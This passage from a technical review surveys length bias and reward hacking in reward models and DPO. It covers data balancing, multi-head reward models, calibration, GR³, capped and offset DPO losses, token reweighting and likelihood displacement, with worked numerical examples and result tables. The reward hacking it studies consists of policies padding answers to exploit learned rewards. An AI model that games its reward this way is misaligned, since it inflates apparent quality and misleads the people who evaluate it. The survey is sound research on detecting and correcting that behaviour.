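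The labels alone hardly explain such a strong effect. Longer answers won 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the StackExchange pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs, yet the correlations between reward and length within prompts were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Part of the explanation may be that the reward models learned little from most training pairs, whose margins stayed near zero over several passes through the data. Where the models were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong.

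### Balancing the pairs and penalizing length

The most direct remedy is to remove pairs until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. In the invented example, a developer with 100 pairs would discard 20 of the 60 in which the longer answer won. The best value of d would then be zero, but the developer would lose a fifth of the data. *A Long Way to Go* balances more finely, matching every size of length difference in bins of 10 tokens, so that chosen answers are, for example, 20 tokens longer as often as they are 20 tokens shorter.

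The paper also tests random pairing, which takes an answer that lost its own comparison and marks it as chosen over an answer to an unrelated prompt. The added pairs train the reward model to favour relevant answers and don't target length directly. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between reward and length within prompts.

| Training data | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
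|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the data removed the correlation between length and reward on two datasets, but it left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance. On StackExchange, a policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and still won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, and the policy from balanced data won only 44% of comparisons.

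On WebGPT, random pairing halved the correlation between reward and length without lowering the reward model's accuracy, and the policy's answers shrank from 230 tokens to 139 with almost no change in win rate. On RLCD, it also reduced the correlation, but the policy's answers grew from 94 tokens to 112, so a lower correlation in the reward model does not guarantee shorter answers.

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and charge the policy for length. The paper's version is

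new reward = reward + (1 − length / N) · s,

where N is a length that the policy should not exceed and s is the typical spread of rewards in a batch. On WebGPT and StackExchange, training failed to converge with this penalty. On RLCD, the answers fell to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

A more basic drawback is that the penalty replaces a reward for length with a preferred length, which will be too long for some questions and too short for others. In the invented example, suppose that every doubling of length adds 0.405 to the reward, with N = 300 and s = 1. Going from 50 to 100 tokens adds 0.17 to the penalty, so the total rises. Going from 200 to 400 adds 0.67 to the penalty, so the total falls. The total is highest at about 175 tokens, whatever the prompt.

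Tripling the drift penalty or leaving long answers out of the PPO updates also tended to shorten answers, but they were still longer than the starting model's. Length still accounted for a similar share of the reward gain within each run. *A Long Way to Go* concludes that the reward model is the main source of the problem. Most later methods target the reward model.

### Separating length from quality during training

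In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train two reward models together: a main expert with 7 billion parameters, meant to learn quality, and a bias expert with 560 million, meant to learn length. Developers keep only the main expert for policy training.

The method is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each possible choice and rescales the results to sum to one. The published formula takes logarithms of the scores, which is impossible for negative scores, so it is more natural to apply the multiplication to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Since σ(m) / σ(−m) = e^m, the product then has a simple form:

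combined probability = σ(m_main + m_bias).

The loss depends only on the sum of the two experts' margins. In the invented example, it is lowest when their margins for the longer answer sum to 0.405. If the bias expert contributes all of this, the main expert does not need to reward length. But the loss is equally low if each expert contributes half, so something besides this loss is needed to confine the length effect to the bias expert.

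Shen and colleagues make the bias expert smaller than the main expert, give it a higher learning rate, and add random noise to its token embeddings. They expect a small, fast-learning model to pick up coarse patterns first, and the noise obscures an answer's meaning more than its length.

The evidence that this works as intended is mixed. A policy trained against the bias expert alone lengthened its answers by 33%, about as much as a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, so the bias expert did learn a preference for length. But in a test with models of four sizes, the bias expert's accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main expert's, reaching 66.7% at the largest size. It had probably learned a good deal about quality too, and training gives the main expert less push to learn whatever the bias expert already explains.

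On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.387 to 0.235 for a BLOOMZ model, but only from 0.263 to 0.242 for a Llama model. Starting from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned Llama, ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34% and the new method by 14%. Human judges gave the new policy a 57.5% win rate against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, though Shen and colleagues note that this evaluation covered only a limited number of samples.

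A second model isn't strictly necessary. ODIN, a method from 2024, puts two output layers, or heads, on one reward model. One head scores quality and the other length, and the developer discards the length head before policy training. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build on the same design. They train each head with its own Bradley-Terry loss and add the term

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length).

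Minimizing the first part pushes the correlation between quality score and length towards zero, and minimizing the second makes the length score follow length as closely as possible. Another term discourages the two heads from using the same directions in the model's internal vector.

Bu and colleagues compute these correlations over a training batch, which mixes answers to different prompts. The quality head can therefore satisfy the correlation term by shifting all its scores for some prompts up or down, while still scoring the longer answer higher in most pairs.

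### When length is part of quality

Longer answers are sometimes better, and a method that removes all influence of length from the reward will score those answers too low. Suppose half of a dataset's prompts ask for an explanation and half ask for a single fact. If annotators choose the longer answer 80% of the time for explanations and 40% of the time for facts, the average is the same 60% as before.

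| Rule for length | Reward for the longer explanation | Reward for the longer factual answer | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for all prompts | 0.41 | 0.41 | 60% |
| No reward for length | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Reward fitted to each kind of prompt | 1.39 | −0.41 | 70% |

Removing the reward for length overcorrects on explanations, where annotators usually want more detail, and corrects too little on factual questions, where a longer answer should score lower. An ordinary reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle learn how length should affect the score for each kind of question. But Bu and colleagues found that their ordinary model scored longer answers higher whether or not annotators had preferred them.

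Their adaptive method adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and produces a weight w. The final score is

quality score + w · length score.

If the longer answer gets a length score of 1 and the shorter one gets 0, the ideal weights in the example would be 1.39 for explanations and −0.41 for facts. The extra heads make scoring only 0.75% slower.

Bu and colleagues compared this method with balancing and ODIN on WebGPT. They report errors separately for pairs in which the longer answer won, which they call length-sensitive, and pairs in which the shorter one won, which they call length-neutral. The names are misleading because the split depends on which answer won, not on what the prompt called for. The last two columns of this table are not in the paper but can be calculated from these separate errors.

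| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer answer won | Errors, shorter answer won | Accuracy if both were equally common | Pairs in which the longer answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% | about 74% |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.2% | about 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% | about 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 61.5% | about 60% |

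The last column assumes that the longer answer won 59% of the test pairs, which is the share that the ordinary model's figures imply.

Much of the 3-point drop in accuracy from balancing comes from the test set. A reward model that favours longer answers is marked correct whenever the longer answer won, whatever the reason. If longer and shorter winners were equally common, balancing would be slightly more accurate than ordinary training. A fall in accuracy on ordinary test pairs is therefore weak evidence of overcorrection. The pattern of errors is better evidence. Models trained with balancing or ODIN make more errors when the longer answer won, so they have overcorrected into a mild preference for short answers.

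The adaptive model favours the longer answer in about 60% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the annotators do. Within pairs, the correlation between reward and length would average about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but the published batch-wide correlation is −0.02. The batch-wide figure evidently fails to show a preference that the method was designed to keep, and it could just as easily fail to show one that a developer wanted to remove.

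After PPO, the policy trained with the adaptive reward wrote answers averaging 228 in length, compared with 261 for the ordinary reward, 125 for the balanced reward and 198 for the starting model. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy to the ordinary one in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28%, with the rest tied. A preference for long answers can't explain this result, because the adaptive policy's answers were shorter. ODIN's policy won 28% of its comparisons and lost 31%, and the balanced policy won 25% and lost 45%.

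The adaptive method's gain in accuracy over ordinary training is less consistent. Accuracy fell from 64.5% to 63.3% with a Llama 3 reward model, and from 63.3% to 62.9% with a larger Vicuna model. On technical questions from StackExchange, which were not part of training, it fell from 60.7% to 59.1%, while on dialogues it rose from 63.4% to 65.1%. The adaptive method still beat balancing and ODIN in all of these tests.

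Bu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model relied on length. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured the gap in accuracy between the two versions. On questions from several Reddit forums, the ordinary model had a larger gap than the adaptive model in every forum. The adaptive model's gap also corresponded more closely to people's preferences, and was wider in forums where their ratings rose more with length.

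Agreement with people's preferences doesn't show that the longer answers were better. If annotators choose padded explanations 80% of the time because they look thorough, an adaptive method will learn to reward padding in explanations. *Preferred, Not Safer* found a similar mismatch between preference and safety in clinical answers. A method that uses only comparison pairs can't tell useful detail from attractive padding when both win equally often. Telling them apart requires a separate judgement of quality, such as checking which claims in the longer answer are correct and relevant.

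### Correcting the scores after training

A developer can keep an existing reward model and subtract the length effect from its scores. This is called calibration. The simplest version scores a sample of answers, fits a straight line to score against length, and uses

corrected score = score − slope · length.

This correction needs no retraining, and it works even when the developer can see only the scores. Lamparth and colleagues give a more general version that fits several features together, such as length and sycophancy, and subtracts only the contribution of the one the developer wants to remove. The correction can also follow a curve instead of a line, which makes sense if going from 50 to 100 words raises the score more than going from 950 to 1,000.

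The result depends on the answers used to fit the slope. In the earlier example with two prompts, a line through all six answers has a slope of +0.036 points per word. If a reward model already deducted 1 point for every extra 10 words, subtracting this slope would increase the deduction to 1.36 points. Fitting the slope within prompts would give −0.1 points per word, and subtracting that would remove the deduction.

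Subtraction also changes the spread of the scores, as Lamparth and colleagues note, so a comparison with the uncorrected reward should hold the divergence from the reference policy fixed. The slope is fitted to sampled answers and may become inaccurate once the policy's answers change.

### Removing several surface features at once

Reward models can exploit other surface features besides length, so some methods try to remove several together. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats verbosity, sycophancy and an agreeable tone as examples of one problem. Its method, PRISM, builds the reward on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel is invariant to certain changes in an answer, meaning that they don't affect its output. If a change in tone is one of these, two answers that differ only in tone should get the same reward.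 The paper reports higher accuracy on tasks unlike the training data and policies that depend less on shortcuts.

Invariance suits tone because a developer can often change an answer's tone without changing its content. It is harder to apply to length, because an answer can get longer by repeating a sentence, which adds nothing, or by including a worked example, which may improve the explanation.

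In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and answer, and that only some of these variables depend on an unwanted feature S, such as length. They prove that a model can recover the information in the variables that don't depend on S if S varies enough to affect every aspect of those that do. Two values of S can be enough.

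The method trains an encoder to compress each text into two sets of numbers and a decoder to reconstruct the text from them. A penalty in the loss keeps the first set statistically independent of S. The method then trains a small reward model on the first set alone, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

A second theorem covers the case where nobody has identified the unwanted feature. Its method compares several annotators and keeps only the variables that influence all of them. This works if the annotators have different quirks, but Ng and colleagues point out that no method of this kind can distinguish a quirk shared by every annotator from a genuine preference. This limitation matters for length bias because most annotators may share a taste for longer answers.

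Their experiments cover sycophancy and irrelevant concepts but not length. To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to training answers so that the phrase usually went with the correct answer, then weakened that link in the test data. In the hardest test, their reward model was 63% accurate and an ordinary one 47%. For shoe reviews in which mentions of colour went with positive ratings and mentions of size with negative ones, the accuracies were 60% and 31%. These are large gains, but the reward models were small networks built on BERT, and the researchers planted or selected the correlations themselves.

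Using this method for length could lead to severe overcorrection. It keeps only variables that are statistically independent of S, which here would be length. More complete answers are generally longer, so the reward model would lose information about completeness along with the padding. The method guarantees that the recovered variables are independent of length, but not that they contain everything people value.

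### Controlling length during policy training

The reward model can keep its bias if policy training compensates for it. In Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, this is the purpose of group relative reward rescaling, or GR³. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely. GR³ first changes each reward to

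new reward = reward / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

With α = 0.33, the chosen value, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The longer answer therefore needs a reward about 25% higher before scaling to match the average one. Each answer's length is compared only with other answers to the same prompt, so a hard question can have long answers without an automatic penalty.

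GR³ can cancel a moderate length bias but not an arbitrarily strong one. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues pass the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. An average-length answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, which GR³ reduces to 0.376. Under the length bias of 0.405 from the invented example, a version twice as long would get 0.6, reduced to 0.361, so doubling the length would lower the reward. But if the longer version scored a full point higher, it would get 0.73, reduced to 0.44, and doubling the length would still raise the reward.

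Shortening a bad answer raises its reward less when the reward is multiplied by a length factor, as in GR³, than when a length penalty is subtracted. Suppose a bad answer of average length has a reward of 0.1 before any adjustment for length. If the subtracted penalty for average length is 0.2, cutting the answer to almost nothing gains 0.2. Under GR³ it gains only 0.025. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a length penalty led to rapid shortening and lower task rewards at every strength they tried. Lamparth and colleagues found that a subtracted penalty could also make a policy overconfident.

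GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes part of this protection. If all the answers in a group have a reward of 0.1, the only differences left after rescaling come from length, and the division enlarges them to the same scale as the differences in any other group. The protection is complete when failed answers score exactly zero, as they can with an automatic check. With a learned reward, the protection depends on how much the rewards vary within the group.

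Li and colleagues choose α by requiring that an answer of average length with the highest reward in its group have a rescaled reward of at least the group average, so that training does not make a typical good answer less likely. They start training with several candidate values and choose the largest that meets this condition in nearly all groups, for example 99.9%. A much larger value of 1.0 shortened answers further but lost much of the improvement in quality.

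For chat, two Qwen3 models were trained against an open reward model and tested on two sets of instructions, with an AI judge scoring their responses.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| 4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| 4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| 8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
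| 8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| 8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO roughly doubled answer length, and on AlpacaEval it nearly tripled the length of the smaller model's answers while lowering the score. GR³ matched or beat GRPO's scores in all four comparisons, and the larger model's answers stayed about as long as before training. Answer length rose during training and then fell. These results are strong evidence that most of the extra length was unnecessary for a good score on these tests, although an AI judge assigned the scores.

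GR³ needs only a reward and a length, so it also works where there is no reward model to correct. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics with GR³ reached 46.9% accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition problems using 8,582 tokens per answer, compared with 44.7% and 12,540 tokens under GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GR³ used 7,504 tokens compared with 10,956 for GRPO, but scored slightly lower, at 41.6 against 42.4.

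### What each method needs, changes and costs

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Cost or main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pairs | Answer lengths | The training data | Discards pairs, and the bias can survive |
| Random pairing | Answers to other prompts | The training data | The policy may still write longer answers |
| Subtracted length penalty | A chosen maximum length | The reward during policy training | Sets one preferred length for all prompts, and training may fail |
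| Product of experts | A second, smaller model during training | The reward model's loss | The small model may also absorb quality |
| Separate quality and length heads | A second head and a correlation term | The reward model's loss and output | Can tip over into favouring short answers |
| Adaptive length weight | Length and prompt heads | How much length counts for each prompt | 0.75% slower scoring, and it keeps the annotators' taste for padding |
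| Calibration | A sample of scored answers | The scores only | A slope fitted across prompts can worsen the bias |
| Representations independent of length | An encoder and decoder trained on the texts | The reward model's input | Loses any quality that varies with length, and has no test on length so far |
| GR³ | Several sampled answers per prompt | The reward during policy training | The penalty needs calibration, and a strong length bias can outweigh it |

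## Applying the constraints in direct preference optimization

A developer who uses DPO has no separate reward model to constrain, but the loss still contains a margin. If L_a is the log-ratio of the chosen answer, ln( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ), and L_b is the log-ratio of the rejected one, the margin is

m = β · (L_a − L_b).

A cap, a required margin or a length correction can act on this margin much as it would in a reward model. But in direct preference optimization, changing the margin changes the policy's own probabilities, which must sum to one over all possible answers.

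### Overoptimization without a reward model

A DPO policy defines its own reward, so researchers can't watch a learned reward and a gold reward diverge. They can still check whether quality falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

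With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When β was low enough to allow a lot of drift, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates:

R(d) = d · (p − q · ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and p and q are fitted constants. It peaks at d = e^(p/q − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support the rise and fall more than this exact formula.

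Accuracy on comparison pairs did not predict the decline. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often the implicit reward ranked a pair correctly and how good the policy's summaries were. A developer who chooses a cap by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs, as Zhou and colleagues did for their reward model, would therefore learn little about how well a DPO policy performs.

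One cause is that the pairs cover only a tiny share of possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and annotators have compared only the first two, with one vote for each. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy's probabilities for these two have changed by the same factor. If all three answers started out equally likely, a policy that gives them probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same loss as one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98%, even if the third answer is nonsense. A cap doesn't help, because it also depends only on the margin between the first two answers.

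Excess length is the best-documented symptom of reward hacking in DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. Chosen answers were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer answers. In one dialogue run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and divergence from the reference model kept growing.

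Park and colleagues also measured how the implicit reward varies with length. They found little or no relationship on the training pairs, but on the policy's own answers length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward. They interpret this as length bias that appears only outside the training data. Some of the relationship may instead come from how the reward is calculated. The implicit reward sums log-ratios over all tokens, and the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which can't be negative, so longer answers tend to have a higher total even if the policy has no length bias. The increase in answer length is better evidence of the bias.

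More recent results with stronger starting models show less growth. Li, Huzhang and colleagues found in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) that DPO lengthened the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 14% when it trained on pairs from UltraFeedback prompts, but by 2% with HelpSteer2 prompts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, answers grew by 3% on UltraFeedback and shrank by 3% on HelpSteer2. Length growth in DPO depends on the data and the starting model, so it is worth measuring before correcting for it.

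### Putting the cap into DPO

Zhou and colleagues call their version for DPO prior-constraints DPO, or PCDPO. The capped loss depends on the two rewards only through their margin, so they can replace m with the difference between implicit rewards:

loss = −ln σ( β(L_a − L_b) ) − ln σ( Δ* − β(L_a − L_b) ).

This is their full expression in this report's notation. The last line of the published derivation appears to have a minus sign where the rejected answer's log-ratio should have a plus. A developer who copied that line would penalize the sum of the two implicit rewards instead of their difference, which would push down the probability of both answers.

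They tested PCDPO on the same dialogue task as before. The table gives each policy's win rates.

| Policy | PandaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 65.75 | 55.77 |
| DPO | 75.64 | 60.96 |
| PCDPO, length-ratio caps | 77.02 | 61.11 |
| PCDPO, embedding caps | 78.11 | 63.91 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-ratio version won about one more of the 805 comparisons than ordinary DPO, so it made almost no difference. The embedding version won about 24 more. That gain of 2.95 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2.4. PandaLM ranks the policies in the same order, with gains of 1.4 and 2.5 points.

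These experiments include no fixed or random caps, and embedding caps vary little from pair to pair on this kind of data, so the gain can't be attributed to similarity. The paper also doesn't report the length of the answers or the value of β.

### How β changes the meaning of the cap

The missing β matters because the cap limits the margin, but the policy's behaviour depends on the log-ratios. At the resting margin of Δ*/2, the log-ratios differ by Δ*/(2β). The next table shows this difference for near-identical answers, whose resting margin is about 2.5.

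| β | Difference in log-ratios | Shift in the odds between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 150 times |
| 0.1 | 25 | 72 billion times |
| 0.05 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times |

With β = 0.1, the log-probabilities of two answers that differ by a comma can still end up 25 nats further apart than they started. The best policy for a separate reward model with a margin of 2.5 and a drift penalty of 0.1 has exactly the same shift. But reinforcement learning may stop well short of its best policy, whereas in DPO the cap acts directly on the log-ratios.

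How extreme a difference of 25 nats is depends on the length of the answers. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so if one answer has 100 tokens and accounts for the whole difference, its log-ratio changes by an average of 0.25 nats per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 1.3. If two answers are identical except for the last token, the whole difference must come from that token, because the shared text contributes the same amount to both log-ratios. The cap therefore allows the largest change per token in pairs that differ in the fewest tokens.

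A developer can limit the difference in log-ratios for near-identical answers to some value D by setting β1 + β3 ≈ 2βD in the formula for the cap. For D = 5 and β = 0.1, the sum is 1, a fifth of the published value. Changing β later requires a new cap. The earlier check for margins above half their cap also works here, using a policy trained with ordinary DPO.

### Fixed targets, offsets and SimPO

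Several other methods set or bound the margin in DPO-style training without using similarity. Here m is the DPO margin, except in SimPO, which uses its own score s.

| Method | Loss for one pair | What happens to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(m) | Grows without limit |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The push stops at 1 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Settles at 1 |
| DPO with an offset | −ln σ(m − M) | Grows without limit, faster for larger M |
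| SimPO | −ln σ(s − γ) | Grows without limit |
| PCDPO | −ln σ(m) − ln σ(Δ* − m) | Settles at Δ*/2 |

IPO is the closest to PCDPO, because its loss also pulls the margin back once it is too wide. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, the target margin is 1 for every pair, so with β = 0.1 the log-ratios settle 10 apart, compared with 25 for near-identical answers under PCDPO. IPO also responds more to disagreement between annotators. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the same answer, its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, about half the margin of 0.99 under the ordinary DPO loss. But the gradient of a squared loss grows in proportion to the error, so a mislabelled pair can have a large influence.

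In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, with little or none in the largest model. This is the best available evidence that pulling back wide margins can help in DPO-style training, but IPO uses the same target for every pair, so the result doesn't show whether the target should depend on length ratio or similarity. SLiC's loss stops pushing a pair apart once the margin reaches 1, yet its win rates rose and fell much as DPO's did. Removing the incentive to widen the margin therefore doesn't seem to be enough, perhaps because updates on other pairs can still widen it.

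Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset in 2024. The offset M is a required margin between the chosen and rejected answers, and it is larger when the chosen answer is much better. With β = 0.1 and M = 1, a pair keeps a gradient weight of at least 0.5 until the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's by 10.

SimPO drops the reference policy and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

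s = (β/|a|) · ln π(a|x) − (β/|b|) · ln π(b|x),

where |a| and |b| are the answers' lengths in tokens. The required margin γ is the same for every pair. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.9 for the chosen answer and −1.1 for the rejected one, with β = 2 and γ = 1. Then s = 0.4 and the gradient weight is 1 − σ(−0.6), or 0.65. Adding more text of the same average probability to either answer would change neither number. SimPO thus combines a length correction with a required margin, but without a reference policy its loss contains nothing that measures drift. Li and colleagues also found it sensitive to both β and γ, so that it needed extensive tuning.

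### Correcting for length inside the loss

Park and colleagues start from the penalized reward that DPO's derivation uses and subtract α for every token in the answer. The same derivation then gives the loss

−ln σ( m + α(|a| − |b|) ).

In effect, this sets a required margin of α(|b| − |a|), which is positive when the chosen answer is shorter and negative when it is longer. With α = 0.01 and a starting margin of zero, the gradient weight is 0.38 if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. Unlike the length ratio, this correction depends on which answer is longer.

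The strength of the length penalty depends on β, as the cap's does. In the formula for the best policy, each extra token multiplies an answer's odds by e^(−α/β). For α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, 50 extra tokens divide the odds by about 150, unless they raise the reward enough to compensate.

The correction brought answer lengths much closer to those of the starting model. At the same β, it made no statistically significant difference to win rates, even though the judge, GPT-4, is known to favour long answers. A corrected policy with a low β wrote answers about as long as an ordinary DPO policy with β = 0.5, and its win rate was close to 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 points higher on summaries. The corrected policy had also moved further from the reference policy, and this extra movement seems to have improved something other than length. In a two-pass dialogue run, the corrected policy kept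 improving and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence.

This correction doesn't cure overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues applied it at a range of divergences, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse than without it. Length is only one of the features a policy can exploit.

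Another approach changes the weight given to each token. DPO's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The log-ratios rise by 4 and 2, and the margin at β = 0.1 grows by 0.2, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better.

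SamPO, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes this imbalance by down-sampling. It draws k tokens at random from each answer, where k is the length of the shorter one, and computes

m = β · (sum of k sampled log-ratios from a − sum of k sampled log-ratios from b).

In the example, both sums are 2 and the margin stays at zero. LD-DPO, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), keeps all the tokens but gives those beyond the length of the shorter answer a weight between 0 and 1. The paper reports 10–40% shorter answers and better performance.

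Li and colleagues tried a simpler rule that multiplies every token's log-ratio in the longer answer by the length ratio itself (shorter length divided by longer), so answers of 200 and 100 tokens get weights of 0.5 and 1. They compared these methods on AlpacaEval 2 after training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

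| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.92 | 22.57 | 1,899 |
| DPO | 48.14 | 51.52 | 2,168 |
| SimPO | 47.56 | 40.72 | 1,756 |
| SamPO | 52.17 | 46.31 | 1,806 |
| LD-DPO | 52.10 | 51.72 | 2,036 |
| Length-ratio weights | 52.60 | 46.36 | 1,796 |
| Optimal transport weights (OTPO) | 53.37 | 47.58 | 1,791 |

Weighting tokens by the length ratio cut the average length by 17% compared with DPO and raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.5 points. In PCDPO, where the same ratio caps the margin, it had almost no effect on the GPT-4 win rate. The ratio appears more useful for balancing the two answers' token counts than for limiting their margin, but the experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is indirect.

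However, the uncorrected win rate fell by 5 points. LD-DPO avoided this drop, perhaps because it keeps some of the extra text's influence. The corrections helped less on other data. On HelpSteer2, where DPO barely lengthened the answers, SamPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.95, compared with 27.91 for DPO.

### Weighting tokens by similarity

OTPO, the last method in the table, brings similarity into DPO at the level of tokens. APLOT uses optimal transport to match whole answers across a batch, whereas OTPO matches tokens between the two answers in a pair. The cost of matching token i of the chosen answer with token j of the rejected one is the distance between the model's internal vectors for them. A plan Γ spreads weight over the token pairs so as to keep the total cost low, with extra terms that stop it from becoming too concentrated or straying too far from equal weights. Each token's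 weight is then

weight of i = Σ_j Γ_ij,

rescaled so that the weights in each answer sum to the length of the shorter one. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other answer get more weight. Li and colleagues reason that content which appears in both answers is more likely to address the question, much as a majority vote tends to pick out the right answer.

OTPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of model and dataset, beating DPO by 0.5 to 5.2 points. Two experts also compared answers to 50 questions. They preferred OTPO's answers to the starting model's in 62% and 64% of cases, and DPO's in 46% and 50%. With so few questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points.

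Correcting for length with the length-ratio weights alone accounts for 4.5 of the 5.2 points in the largest gain. When Li and colleagues kept the transport weights but let each answer's weights sum to its own length, the length-controlled win rate fell back to 48.51 and the average length rose to 2,167, almost the same as for DPO.

The reasoning about shared content also fails for pairs with one decisive error. If two proofs are identical up to the word "even" in one and "odd" in the other, the text before that word has the same log-ratio in both answers and cancels out of the margin. Extra weight on the shared text would not change the margin, and it could leave less weight for the word that makes the proof right or wrong.

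### When both answers become less likely

Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

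DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, even when the model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. In these experiments, the prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama 3 was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability went to variants of "yes", which is harmless.

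A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its internal state by that word's vector. Suppose the state is a single number and the vectors are 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to raise the state, because −2 is greater than −3. But raising the state by 1 adds 2 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 2 from the score of "No".

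| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5% | +2 | 75% |
| No | 85% | −2 | 24% |
| Never | 10% | −3 | 1% |

The probability of "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the label required, but the model now usually says "Yes". "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the difference between those vectors is mostly unrelated to what the words have in common. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the words that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align with the difference between the chosen and rejected words' vectors.

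For longer answers, their theory leads to a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_a be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all token positions in the chosen answer, and H_b the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H_a · H_b − ‖H_a‖².

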